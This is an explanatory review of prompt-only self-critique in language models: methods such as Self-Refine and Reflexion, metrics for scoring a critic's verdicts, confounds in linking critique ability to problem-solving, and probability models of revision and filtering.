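# Prompt-only self-critique in language models, and whether critique ability predicts problem-solving

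## What prompt-only self-critique is and how it is scored

In prompt-only self-critique, a user asks a large language model a question, then prompts the same model to look for mistakes in its answer and usually to write a better one. The model isn't specially trained to do this checking, and it isn't told whether its answer was right. The method is appealing largely because it needs no new data and only a few extra calls to the model.

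*Critic-CoT*, by Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024, later published in the Findings of ACL 2025), opens with two claims about research on prompt-only self-critique. The first is that existing methods are too simple because they mostly rely on a basic prompt that asks the model to point straight to the error, without examining the solution step by step and without any training in criticism, so the criticism is often wrong. The second is that hardly anyone had closely studied how a model's ability to criticise relates to its ability to solve problems, although both draw on the same knowledge inside the model.

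To explain the first claim, Zheng and colleagues borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and classify the basic prompt as System 1. Their complaint combines two factors, whether the critique goes step by step and whether the model was trained to produce it. Either can change without the other, since a user can ask for a step-by-step critique with a prompt alone, and a developer can train a model to give verdicts without steps. Their remedy, training a model on step-by-step critiques, changes both.

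### The loop on one word problem

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes the full prompts from its tests on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. One problem is to work out how much Christina will spend on gift bags for her birthday party. She invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't show up. The bags cost 2 dollars each.

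The loop starts with an ordinary request, "Can you solve the following math problem?" The problem follows, with an instruction to explain the reasoning and give the final number in a fixed format so that a program can extract it. In one example, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, subtracted four absent friends from 16 and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which already accounted for the absences. This gave a wrong answer of 9 bags and 18 dollars.

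The critique prompt comes next: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model wrote that it had made a mistake and recalculated: three quarters of 16 is 12 bags, which cost 24 dollars. The last prompt is "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer." The model repeated its new calculation and gave the right answer, 24 dollars. But a critique can lead to a right answer without identifying the real error. Here, the model wrote that it had been wrong to state that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is exactly what the problem states.

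The same prompts can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In another problem from the same test, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost 5 dollars, and the model must work out what he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 first gave the correct answer, 75 dollars. When told to find problems, it reported one that did not exist, multiplied the daily cost of 2.50 dollars by 15 instead of 30, and changed its answer to 37.50 dollars. The wording of the critique prompt implies that the answer contains a problem. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings, one of which begins "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect."

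In all these exchanges the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives a result. Researchers call this chain-of-thought, and the model can use it for the critique as well as the solution. *Critic-CoT* prompts the model to evaluate an attempt and end its discussion of each step with a fixed line marking that step correct or incorrect. In the problem about Christina's gift bags, the model would accept the subtraction that leaves 12 guests and should stop at the multiplication by 0.75, because that figure already allows for absentees. The revision can then start from the faulty step instead of the beginning.

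Some models now run a version of the loop without being asked. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and these chains often contain remarks such as "wait" or "let me check". Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched for such phrases in the solutions of 21 models. They found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, but in 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. These counts measure how often a model writes as if it were checking, not whether the check caught anything. Still, an experiment that gives a reasoning model a critique prompt tests the effect of an additional check, rather than the only check as it would with an older model. Zheng and colleagues argue that the explicit loop keeps the advantage of control, because the user decides how many rounds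 of criticism to run, whereas a reasoning model may go on reconsidering an easy problem.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two methods from 2023 made the loop popular. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model with separate prompts for the first answer, the feedback and the refinement. Each prompt contained a few worked examples. The feedback examples showed the model how to criticize usefully, by identifying a particular passage and proposing a concrete change. The refinement prompt also included all earlier drafts and criticisms, so that the model would not repeat a mistake. The loop ended when the feedback contained a stop signal, or after four rounds at most.

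Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, Madaan and colleagues reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points, but the gains were very uneven. With GPT-4, the share of dialogue responses that won a preference comparison rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On maths word problems, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%, while GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. They explain the maths results by saying that the model could not tell whether there was an error. For 94% of the maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that "everything looks good". The paper that did most to spread the loop therefore already contained a warning about using it for reasoning, which requires finding one bad line in a calculation that reads smoothly rather than making a reply more engaging.

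Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) designed the *Reflexion* loop for agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many steps. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model reads both and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The actor receives up to three of these reflections when it tries again.

The evaluator is where Reflexion parts company with prompt-only self-critique, because it needs some signal of success or failure. What supplied the signal depended on the task:

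- For HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, a program compared the agent's answer with the correct one, and the agent retried only the questions it had failed.
- For AlfWorld, a set of simulated household chores, the environment reported when a chore was complete. To decide when a run had gone wrong, the researchers tried both a language model's judgement and a simple rule, which flagged an agent that kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions.
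- For programming, the model wrote up to six small tests of its own, and a computer ran them.

Zheng and colleagues say Reflexion requires the true success signal from the environment. That is accurate for HotPotQA but less so for programming, where the tests could be wrong. The tests still mattered. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 60% with no loop, 68% with full Reflexion, and 52% with reflection but no tests. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop from 60% to 52% to the agent's inability to tell when its program was already correct, which led it to make harmful edits. The drop is only four problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the explanation fits the Terry's yogurts example.

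### Where the feedback comes from

These differences explain why researchers could report both that self-correction works and that it fails. Huang and colleagues introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for when a model revises its answer using only its own abilities. External feedback is any information from outside the model, such as a person's comment, a search result, a calculator result, the output of a program, or another model's opinion. An oracle label is an extreme case, in which the experimenter checks the model's answer against the correct one and feeds the result into the loop.

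Oracle labels help because, in a typical set-up, the loop revises an answer only if the label marks it as wrong, so it can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. When Madaan and colleagues added such labels to their maths test, GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, whereas it had gained nothing without them. ChatGPT's gain grew from 0.2 to 1.4 points and GPT-4's from 0.2 to 0.9. The labels are useless outside an experiment, because anyone who already has the correct answer doesn't need the model to find it.

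Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, sorted the literature along these lines. They put Self-Refine under intrinsic self-correction, Reflexion's HotPotQA experiments under oracle feedback, and its game and programming experiments under external tools. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language feedback, still treats self-critique and externally grounded critique as separate families, and names circularity as the main problem with self-critique. If a model got a question wrong because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it also lacks that knowledge when it acts as critic. Running a test or looking up a fact avoids this problem by bringing in information from outside the model.

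### Revising one answer or filtering many

Besides improving a single answer, a critique can be used to discard answers. In a majority vote, also called self-consistency, the user has the model answer the same question many times, with some randomness in the wording of each attempt, and takes the most frequent final answer. A critic can remove suspect attempts before the count.

Suppose ten attempts at the gift-bag problem give 18 dollars five times, 24 dollars four times and 32 dollars once. A plain vote returns 18, which is wrong. The model then criticises each attempt and rejects three of the 18s, one of the 24s and the 32. That leaves two votes for 18 and three for 24, so the vote now returns the right answer. The critic is mediocre, since it accepted two wrong attempts and rejected a right one, but the filter still worked because it rejected wrong attempts at a higher rate than right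 ones. If it had accepted all five 18s, the vote would still have returned 18.

Filtering requires less of the model than revising does. To revise well, the model has to notice the error, fix it, and stop once the answer is right, and Zheng and colleagues point out that mistakes can accumulate along the way. When filtering, the model only has to judge whether each answer is correct. However, filtering requires multiple attempts, each with its own critique, and it can only select among answers the model has already produced.

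Majority voting is also the obvious alternative to self-critique, since it too uses extra calls on one question. Kamoi and colleagues do not count it as self-correction, because it does not refine an answer, but treat it as a baseline that self-correction should beat. One round of self-critique takes three calls (answer, critique, revision), so a fair comparison is with a vote over three answers, since comparing it with a single answer makes it look better than it is.

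### Scoring the verdicts

Both uses depend on the verdict, so most studies of critique ability begin by scoring verdicts. The experimenter collects answers, checks them against an answer key, has the critic accept or reject each one, and counts the four possible outcomes. The table below shows these counts for a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
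|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these counts:

- Verdict accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is (54 + 16) / 100 = 70%.
- The true positive rate (TPR), the share of right answers that the critic accepts, is 54 / 60 = 90%.
- The false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts, is 24 / 40 = 60%.
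- Precision in error detection, the share of rejected answers that really are wrong, is 16 / 22 = 73%.
- Recall in error detection, the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects, is 16 / 40 = 40%. It always equals 100% minus the FPR.
- Error-detection F1, the harmonic mean of that precision and recall, is 2 × 0.727 × 0.400 / (0.727 + 0.400) = 0.52.

If 60% of answers are correct, a critic with 70% accuracy is only 10 points better than one that accepts everything. ChatGPT solved about 75% of the maths problems in *Self-Refine*, so a critic that approved all of its answers would have had a verdict accuracy of about 75% without detecting any errors. This is the main reason for reporting F1, which gives such a critic zero.

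F1 has the opposite weakness because it can reward a critic for rejecting everything. A critic that rejected all 100 answers in the table would have a precision of 40% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 would be 0.57, higher than the 0.52 of the critic that tried to tell right answers from wrong ones. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well 17 models judge and correct given answers, reports F1 in percent and lists 50.80 as the score of random guessing. About 52% of the answers in the test are wrong, so a critic that scored 60 would beat random guessing but do worse than one that rejected everything, which would score about 68.

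Verdict accuracy and error-detection F1 also change with the solver, even when the critic stays the same. If the critic keeps its TPR of 90% and FPR of 60% but judges 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, it accepts 81 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Verdict accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, while error-detection F1 falls from 0.52 to 0.35. A strong model that judges its own answers is in this position because it has few errors to find. To avoid this problem, Lin and colleagues had every model judge the same set of answers.

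Lu and colleagues proposed verifier gain, a measure closer to practical use. It is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy. In the table, 54 of the 78 accepted answers are right, or 69.2%, and the solver's accuracy is 60%, so the gain is 9.2 points. A user would approach this improvement by drawing new answers until the critic accepted one, with no limit on tries. If the solver got 90 of 100 answers right, the same critic's gain would be 3.1 points.

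The answer key is also imperfect, because most studies mark a solution as right if its final answer matches, and a solution can reach the right number through a faulty step. Zheng and colleagues read 100 right-answer solutions by GPT-4 Turbo to problems from MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and found that 93 were sound throughout. A critic that correctly objected to one of the other seven would be marked wrong.

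Papers also disagree about which class counts as positive. *Critic-CoT* and *CriticBench* count wrong answers as positive, so their precision and recall measure error detection. Lu and colleagues count right answers as positive. Under their convention, the critic in the table has a precision of 69%, a recall of 90% and an F1 of 0.78. The same verdicts give an F1 of 0.52 when wrong answers are positive. Shinn and colleagues use "false positive" differently. Their rate is the share of programs passing the model's own tests that are incorrect, which was 1.4% on one set of Python problems and 16.3% on another. For the critic in the table, the equivalent rate is 24 / 78, or 31%, while the FPR as defined above is 60%.

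## What it would mean for critique to predict solving, and what evidence that takes

Researchers make different claims about the link between critique ability and solving. Lin and colleagues compared models with one another and reported that the better judges of answers were also the better solvers. Zheng and colleagues trained one model to criticise and concluded that the two abilities reinforce each other. Evidence for one of these findings doesn't establish the other, though both could be summarised as "critique predicts solving". It helps to separate four claims: ranking, item, transfer and pay-off. Each has its own main confound, meaning another factor that could produce the same result.

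### Four claims

The ranking claim is that models that critique better also solve better. Testing it requires measuring many models on how accurately they solve problems and how well they judge the same set of answers. The main confound is general ability, since a larger and better-trained model tends to do better on nearly any test. If the correlation between critique and solving vanished among models of equal general ability, a critique score would add nothing to what an ordinary benchmark already tells us about solving.

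The item claim is that a single model judges answers more accurately on questions it can solve than on questions it can't. Testing this takes paired results, in which the model tries to solve each question in one session and judges somebody else's solution to it in another. The main confound is difficulty, because an easy question is easier both to solve and to judge. The claim would fail if, among equally difficult questions with equally good solutions to judge, the model judged no more accurately on the ones it had solved.

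The transfer claim is that training one ability raises the other. Only a training experiment can test this. A researcher trains copies of one model on different material, such as critiques and ordinary solutions, and then measures how well each copy solves problems without a critique step. But a critique of a maths solution contains maths, often written by a stronger model, so a copy could learn the maths without learning to criticise. If a copy trained on the same amount of ordinary solutions from the same stronger model solved just as many problems, that would count against transfer.

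Some evidence against transfer is weaker than it looks. In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to judge solutions to grade-school maths problems, and several maths-specialised models scored very poorly. MetaMath-70B accepted 7.8% of right solutions and rejected 0.3% of wrong ones, so in most cases it can't have given a usable verdict. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the usual answer format, which left the model unable to follow the instructions. The result shows that training on solving can damage a model's ability to take the critique test, which doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks judgement.

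The most important claim for users is that better self-critique raises a model's final accuracy. To test this, a study would compare final accuracy with and without self-critique, using critics of different quality on the model's own answers. The main confound is extra computation, so the baseline should be a majority vote that uses the same number of model calls. If final accuracy stayed the same or fell as the critic improved, that would count against the claim.

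### How one claim can hold while another fails

Suppose Model A solves 60 of 100 questions and judges 70% of given answers correctly, while Model B solves 80 and judges 85% correctly. The ranking claim holds for this pair because the better judge is also the better solver. But the item claim fails for Model A if its verdicts are right 70% of the time both on the questions it solved and on those it didn't.

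Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems also tended to be more accurate verifiers, but they gained no more than other models from filtering their own answers. The better solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. A study that reported only verifier accuracy would have missed this.

A better critique score can go with a worse outcome. In the Critic-CoT paper, Zheng and colleagues compared seven trained versions of Llama-3-70B on 500 MATH problems. An intermediate version had the highest error-detection F1, 76.5%, yet its accuracy fell from 53.2% to 41.2% when it revised its answers. It caught 93.7% of wrong solutions, but its precision was only 64.6%, which implies that it also rejected roughly half of the right ones and sent them to be rewritten.

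### General ability and partial correlation

Language models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on almost any other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.82 among eight common benchmarks, on subjects as different as commonsense and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks to a single factor. If a critique test were just another benchmark, its scores should therefore have a correlation of about 0.8 with solving scores.

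In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, using the weighted sum that varies most across models, then correlated each safety benchmark with that score. One test of how well chatbots satisfy human preferences had a correlation of 0.79, so a higher score on it mostly indicated a more capable model. The same procedure would work for a critique benchmark.

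To find out what remains after allowing for general ability, a researcher can use a partial correlation. In effect, this predicts each model's critique score from its general ability, does the same for its solving score, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. With C for critique, S for solving and G for general ability, the formula is:

r(C,S given G) = [r(C,S) − r(C,G) × r(S,G)] / √[(1 − r(C,G)²) × (1 − r(S,G)²)]

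Suppose, as an invented example, that critique and solving correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.85 with general ability. General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 between them. Controlling for general ability reduces the correlation from 0.80 to a partial correlation of (0.80 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225), or about 0.28.

The partial correlation is very sensitive to how strongly each score correlates with general ability. It would be 0.54 if both correlations were 0.75, and −0.05 if both were 0.90. A poor measure of general ability can therefore leave much of the confound in place. A single average may be a poor measure, since *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). Including the solving test in the measure of general ability is the opposite mistake, because it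 removes part of the relation under study.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues had both solving and critique scores for 15 models. If a partial correlation of 0.28 came from 15 models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.7, which is compatible with no relation or a strong one. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, when they compared safety tests for AI agents. Two scores had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models.

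### Confounds in the answers and verdicts

Critics often do much better on right answers than on wrong ones, or the reverse, so the mix of answers can make critique and solving look related when they aren't. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, gave models a written solution and asked them to identify the first wrong step or say there was none. This tests whether a model can locate an error as well as whether it can judge the solution. GPT-5 did this correctly for 70.5% of the MATH problems it had solved itself and 24.6% of those it hadn't.

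That gap may not support the item claim, because it could come from the mix of solutions GPT-5 was judging. GPT-5 succeeded on 87.4% of error-free solutions and only 7.4% of flawed ones. Suppose that 79% of the problems it solved came with an error-free solution, against 21% of the problems it failed. These shares alone would give success rates of about 71% and 24%, almost exactly the observed gap, even if solving a problem didn't help GPT-5 judge a solution to it. An imbalance in this direction is plausible, since another model is more likely to have written a correct solution to a problem that GPT-5 can solve. Zhang and colleagues don't break the comparison down by whether the solution contained an error. Their solving scores are also suspiciously low. GPT-5 got 30.5%, while the much older Llama-3-70B got 50.4% on Zheng and colleagues' sample of MATH, so some of the problems counted as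 unsolved may have been solved.

A critic's score also depends on which model wrote the wrong answers. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's work. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by the small Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to make surface errors such as contradicting themselves, whereas a strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there. A critic that does very well on weak models' answers may therefore be poor at checking its own. But if each model judges only its own answers, the strongest models have the hardest errors to find, which can hide or even reverse the true ranking of critique ability.

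A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong reason. Without worked examples in its prompt, Llama3-8B rejected 98.3% of the wrong solutions in Zeng and colleagues' test, but identified the first wrong step and explained the error for only 15.0%. It accepted just 3.2% of the right solutions, so it was rejecting almost everything. GPT-4-Turbo distinguished right solutions from wrong ones much better, accepting 69.5% of the right ones and rejecting 91.8% of the wrong ones, but it explained only 46.3% of the errors.

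Those are old models, and there is little newer evidence. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two answers was better and, on a hard subset, checked the reasons behind correct choices. The reason supported the choice in 44.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 83.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the 95% intervals (11–78% and 50–100%) overlap heavily. Strict scoring of reasons can also understate critique ability. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 correctly objected to a claim about the signs of sine and cosine but got no credit because it gave the wrong step number.

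Models sometimes judge an answer by solving the problem again. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often did this and compared their own answer with the given one. When verifiers wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own working contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. To the extent that models critique by solving the problem again, their critique scores measure solving ability. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to predict solving, but it weakens any argument that critique is a separate skill that correlates with solving.

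### What a convincing study would include

No single experiment can settle all four claims, since transfer needs training and the others don't. A convincing body of work would have these features:

- **The same questions for both tasks.** Otherwise a difference in subject or difficulty between two question sets could create or hide a relation. Zhou and colleagues had every model both solve and judge the same problems, 2,347 of them in maths.
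- **Answers of matched difficulty.** Models should judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers, written by solvers of similar strength to problems of similar difficulty. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem from each of their 15 models to estimate its difficulty, then kept eight from each, half of them right where possible. The precaution mattered, because the relation between solving and judging was nearly linear on medium problems and much weaker on hard ones.
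- **Separate TPR and FPR.** A combined score can conceal which kind of judgement goes with ability. When Wang and colleagues had models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, F1 for spotting unsafe records correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated with it at only 0.16.
- **Prediction on models not used for the fit.** A researcher should estimate the relation on some models, forecast the solving accuracy of others from their critique scores, and check whether this beats a forecast from general ability alone. It is safest to hold out all of one developer's models together, since they tend to resemble one another. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, their correlation of 0.02 moved anywhere from −0.22 to 0.39.
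- **Training comparisons matched for data and compute.** The critique-trained model and its rival need the same starting point, teacher, problems and amount of training text, and the same number of calls at test time. Zheng and colleagues trained a rival on one GPT-4 Turbo solution per problem and scored its first answers. Critic-CoT learned from critiques and corrections of both right and wrong attempts, and in that comparison it could also revise its answers before scoring.

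## Theory: how critique turns into accuracy

### Is checking easier than solving?

The hope that a model can improve its own answers rests largely on the idea that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. This idea comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. In graph colouring, a standard example, the task is to give every point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. With three colours, a network of 20 points has about 3.5 billion possible colourings. But if none of its connections cross, there are at most 54 of them, so a computer can check any colouring by comparing at most 54 pairs of points. No known method finds valid colourings quickly for all large networks. If language models have the same advantage when checking, a model could spot a mistake even in its answer to a problem it had failed to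 solve.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, object that a problem's complexity need not determine how a language model performs on it. Complexity theory describes how many steps a computer needs to run an algorithm, but they suspect that a language model works more by "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles its training data. If so, it matters little that an algorithm could check a colouring in 54 steps, because the model isn't running it. In most of their experiments, GPT-4's results got worse when it criticised its own answers.

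This objection shows that the argument is incomplete, but checking need not be hard for language models. A model that writes a step-wise critique can go through all 54 connections in turn, so the check is short for the model too. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given model does this reliably.

The complexity argument also applies to only some tasks. Lu and colleagues point out that a Sudoku solution is quick to check, whereas judging an answer to a factual question takes much the same knowledge as answering it. Maths word problems fall somewhere in between. A critic can check a written solution line by line, but a bare answer of 24 dollars has no steps to inspect.

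Even a model that is better at checking answers than at solving problems may not gain accuracy from self-critique. The result also depends on how many of its initial answers are right, since self-critique can lead it to change right answers to wrong ones.

### One round of revision

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes self-correction with two probabilities. The confidence level (CL) is the probability that a correct answer stays correct after self-correction, and the critique score (CS) is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct.

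Let p be the model's accuracy before self-correction. A final answer can be right in two ways. Either the model was right at first and stayed right, which has probability p × CL, or it was wrong and repaired its answer, which has probability (1 − p) × CS. Adding these gives:

accuracy after = p × CL + (1 − p) × CS

This holds for any model and any prompt, because it only counts where the right answers came from.

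Yang and colleagues measured both probabilities for 11 models. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B had a CL of 91.7% and a CS of 44.9%. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get 710 right at first, then change 59 of those to wrong answers and correct 130 of the 290 it had missed. Its accuracy therefore rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo had a higher CL of 96.8%, but its initial accuracy was already 93.6% and its CS was 23.9%. Out of 1,000 questions, it would change 30 right answers to wrong ones and correct only 15 of the 64 it had missed, so its accuracy fell to 92.1%.

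A model breaks even when repairs equal losses, which requires a CS of p × (1 − CL) / (1 − p). For GPT-4 Turbo this is 0.936 × 0.032 / 0.064, or about 47%, roughly twice the 24% it achieved. Llama-3-8B needed only 20%. Most of the difference comes from the models' starting accuracies. With the same CL and CS but a starting accuracy of 71.0%, GPT-4 Turbo would have gained 4.7 points. Its CS is a rough estimate because Yang and colleagues tested it on 500 questions and it got only about 32 wrong per attempt, but 24% is still far below 47%.

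*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the same accounting to show how steeply the requirement rises with starting accuracy. At 75%, the repair rate must be at least 3 times the rate at which the model spoils right answers. At 95%, it must be at least 19 times as high. A model that starts at 95% and spoils more than about 5% of its right answers will therefore lose accuracy even if it repairs every error.

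The problem also affects models trained to reason. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 1,319 GSM8K questions. The model first answered 1,220 correctly, then fixed 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right answers to wrong ones when it revised. A length limit cut off its first chain of reasoning on 650 questions, so it might have behaved differently with a higher limit. Across 29 models, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

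Many studies report only accuracy before and after self-correction, which isn't enough to work out CL and CS. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, self-correction reduced GPT-4's right answers from 191 out of 200 to 183. Reitich notes that GPT-4 could have fixed none of its nine errors and changed eight right answers to wrong ones, or fixed all nine and changed 17. Its CS could therefore have been anything from 0 to 100%.

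The critique score doesn't measure critique ability alone. For their main results, Yang and colleagues repeated the question without asking the models to look for mistakes. A second attempt can also go better for reasons unrelated to finding an error. In Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, one of the largest gains. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 71.0% on its first attempt in Yang and colleagues' tests. Zhang's first prompt or answer format probably lowered the newer model's initial score, and the second pass may have partly corrected for that.

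### Repeating the loop

If CL and CS stay the same from one round to the next, the formula can be applied again to each new accuracy. Accuracy then moves towards a limit:

limit = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

At this limit, the model changes as many right answers to wrong ones as wrong answers to right ones. The limit is 84.4% accuracy for Llama-3-8B and 88.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by CL − CS, which is 0.47 for Llama-3-8B and 0.73 for GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the accuracies calculated from the measured CL and CS.

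| Round | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.0% | 93.6% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 81.5% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 90.3% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 89.7% |
| 5 | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| Limit | 84.4% | 88.2% |

The starting accuracy does not affect the limit, only whether the model approaches it from below or above. A single round of self-critique therefore raises accuracy if the model starts below the limit and lowers it if the model starts above.

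Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and call it an upper bound. This is correct for Llama-3-8B, but when a model's accuracy starts above the limit, as GPT-4 Turbo's does, it falls toward the limit, which is then a lower bound. They describe the same kind of decline for Llama-3-8B when the prompt was "Are you sure?", which made the model abandon more right answers.

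To test the theory, they estimated CL and CS from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves closely matched the results. They also gave Llama-3-8B sets of prepared first answers, ranging from 0% to 100% correct, and its accuracy moved towards the same value each time.

CL and CS may not stay constant. Yang and colleagues argue that the number of earlier rounds can't matter for any one question, because the model is given only its latest answer. This wouldn't apply to a loop such as Self-Refine, which keeps earlier drafts in the prompt. Even where it does apply, the averages over a set of questions can change, because the questions still answered wrong tend to be the hardest to repair.

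Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, and oracle labels prevent it from spoiling right ones. On half of the questions it repairs a wrong answer 80% of the time, and on the other half it never does. Its CS is 40% in the first round, which leaves 60 errors. Only 10 of these are repairable, so the second round fixes 8 and CS drops to 13%. With a constant CS, the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%, but the model will never repair 50 of the errors.

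Yang and colleagues show that CL and CS barely changed over several rounds, which supports treating them as constant, but they show this only for Llama-3-8B. Reitich found that such averages can mislead when the mix of questions changes. In that experiment, Mistral solved arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, guided by a worked solution from Llama 3.2. Average repair and loss rates predicted its accuracy to within 0.8 points when all levels were equally common. For problems from a single level, the prediction was off by 7.1 points on average, and using separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points. Mistral wasn't criticising its own work here, but repeated self-correction also changes the mix of questions behind the wrong answers. The limits of 84% and 88% are therefore extrapolations from one round, and they become less reliable as the number of rounds grows.

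### Filtering answers

When a critic only filters answers, nothing needs repairing. If the solver is right with probability p, it produces a right answer that the critic accepts with probability p × TPR, and a wrong answer that the critic accepts with probability (1 − p) × FPR. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Verifier gain is this precision minus the solver's accuracy, p. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If p is 60%, precision is 0.54 / 0.74, or 73%, for a gain of 13 points. If p is 95%, precision is 0.855 / 0.88, or 97%, for a gain of only 2 points. The gain is smaller for the stronger solver because there are fewer errors to remove.

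Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR / FPR, which is 1.8 for this critic. The weaker solver's odds rise from 1.5 to 2.7 and the stronger solver's from 19 to 34, but odds of 19 already mean 95% accuracy, so the stronger solver has little room to improve. The gain is also small for a very weak solver, because the critic has few right answers to accept. With this critic, the gain peaks at nearly 15 percentage points, when the solver is right about 43% of the time.

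Another way to value a critic is by the relative reduction in the error rate, rather than the gain in points. For the solver at 60%, filtering cuts the error rate by about a third, from 40% to 27%. For the solver at 95%, it cuts the error rate by 43%, from 5% to 2.8%. Someone who cares about the number of remaining errors may find the critic more useful with the stronger solver.

The formula treats all questions as one pool, which can overstate what a user gains by drawing answers until the critic accepts one. Suppose a solver is right every time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other half, so its overall accuracy is again 60%. Filtering can't improve accuracy on the first half. On the second half, it raises accuracy from 20% to 31%. Overall accuracy rises to 65.5%, a gain of 5.5 points instead of 13.

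Lu and colleagues compared verifier gain with the results of actual resampling for 144 pairs of solver and critic. Pairs with a higher verifier gain tended to improve more, and the relation was stronger with ten attempts per question than with three. However, verifier gain could rank the pairs well and still overstate how much each will improve.

### A critic that solves the problem again

So far, TPR and FPR could take any values. They depend on solving ability if the critic solves the problem afresh and accepts the given answer only when it matches its own, as Zhou and colleagues often saw verifiers do. Let q be the critic's accuracy at solving, and let m be the probability that the critic and the solver give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If their attempts are independent, then:

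TPR = q

FPR = (1 − q) × m

The critic accepts a right answer exactly when it solves the problem, so its TPR equals its solving accuracy. For a given m, it also accepts fewer wrong answers as it gets better at solving. Among such critics, the ranking claim (better solvers are better critics) and the item claim (each critic judges more accurately on questions it can solve) would both be true by construction.

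Such a critic is good at catching errors that vary from one attempt to the next, because its own answer is unlikely to match them, but it misses errors that it repeats. Suppose a model answers the gift-bag problem with 18 dollars 80% of the time and with the correct 24 dollars 20% of the time. When it checks by solving again, it accepts a proposed answer of 18 dollars 80% of the time and one of 24 dollars 20% of the time. If a user draws answers until the model accepts one, the accepted answer will be right only 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 6% of the time, down from 20%.

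If the model instead gave the correct answer 80% of the time, the same procedure would raise its accuracy on this problem to 94%. In both cases the procedure favours whichever answer the model gives most often, as a majority vote does. A critic that only re-solves the problem therefore provides no information beyond what a user could get by sampling more answers.

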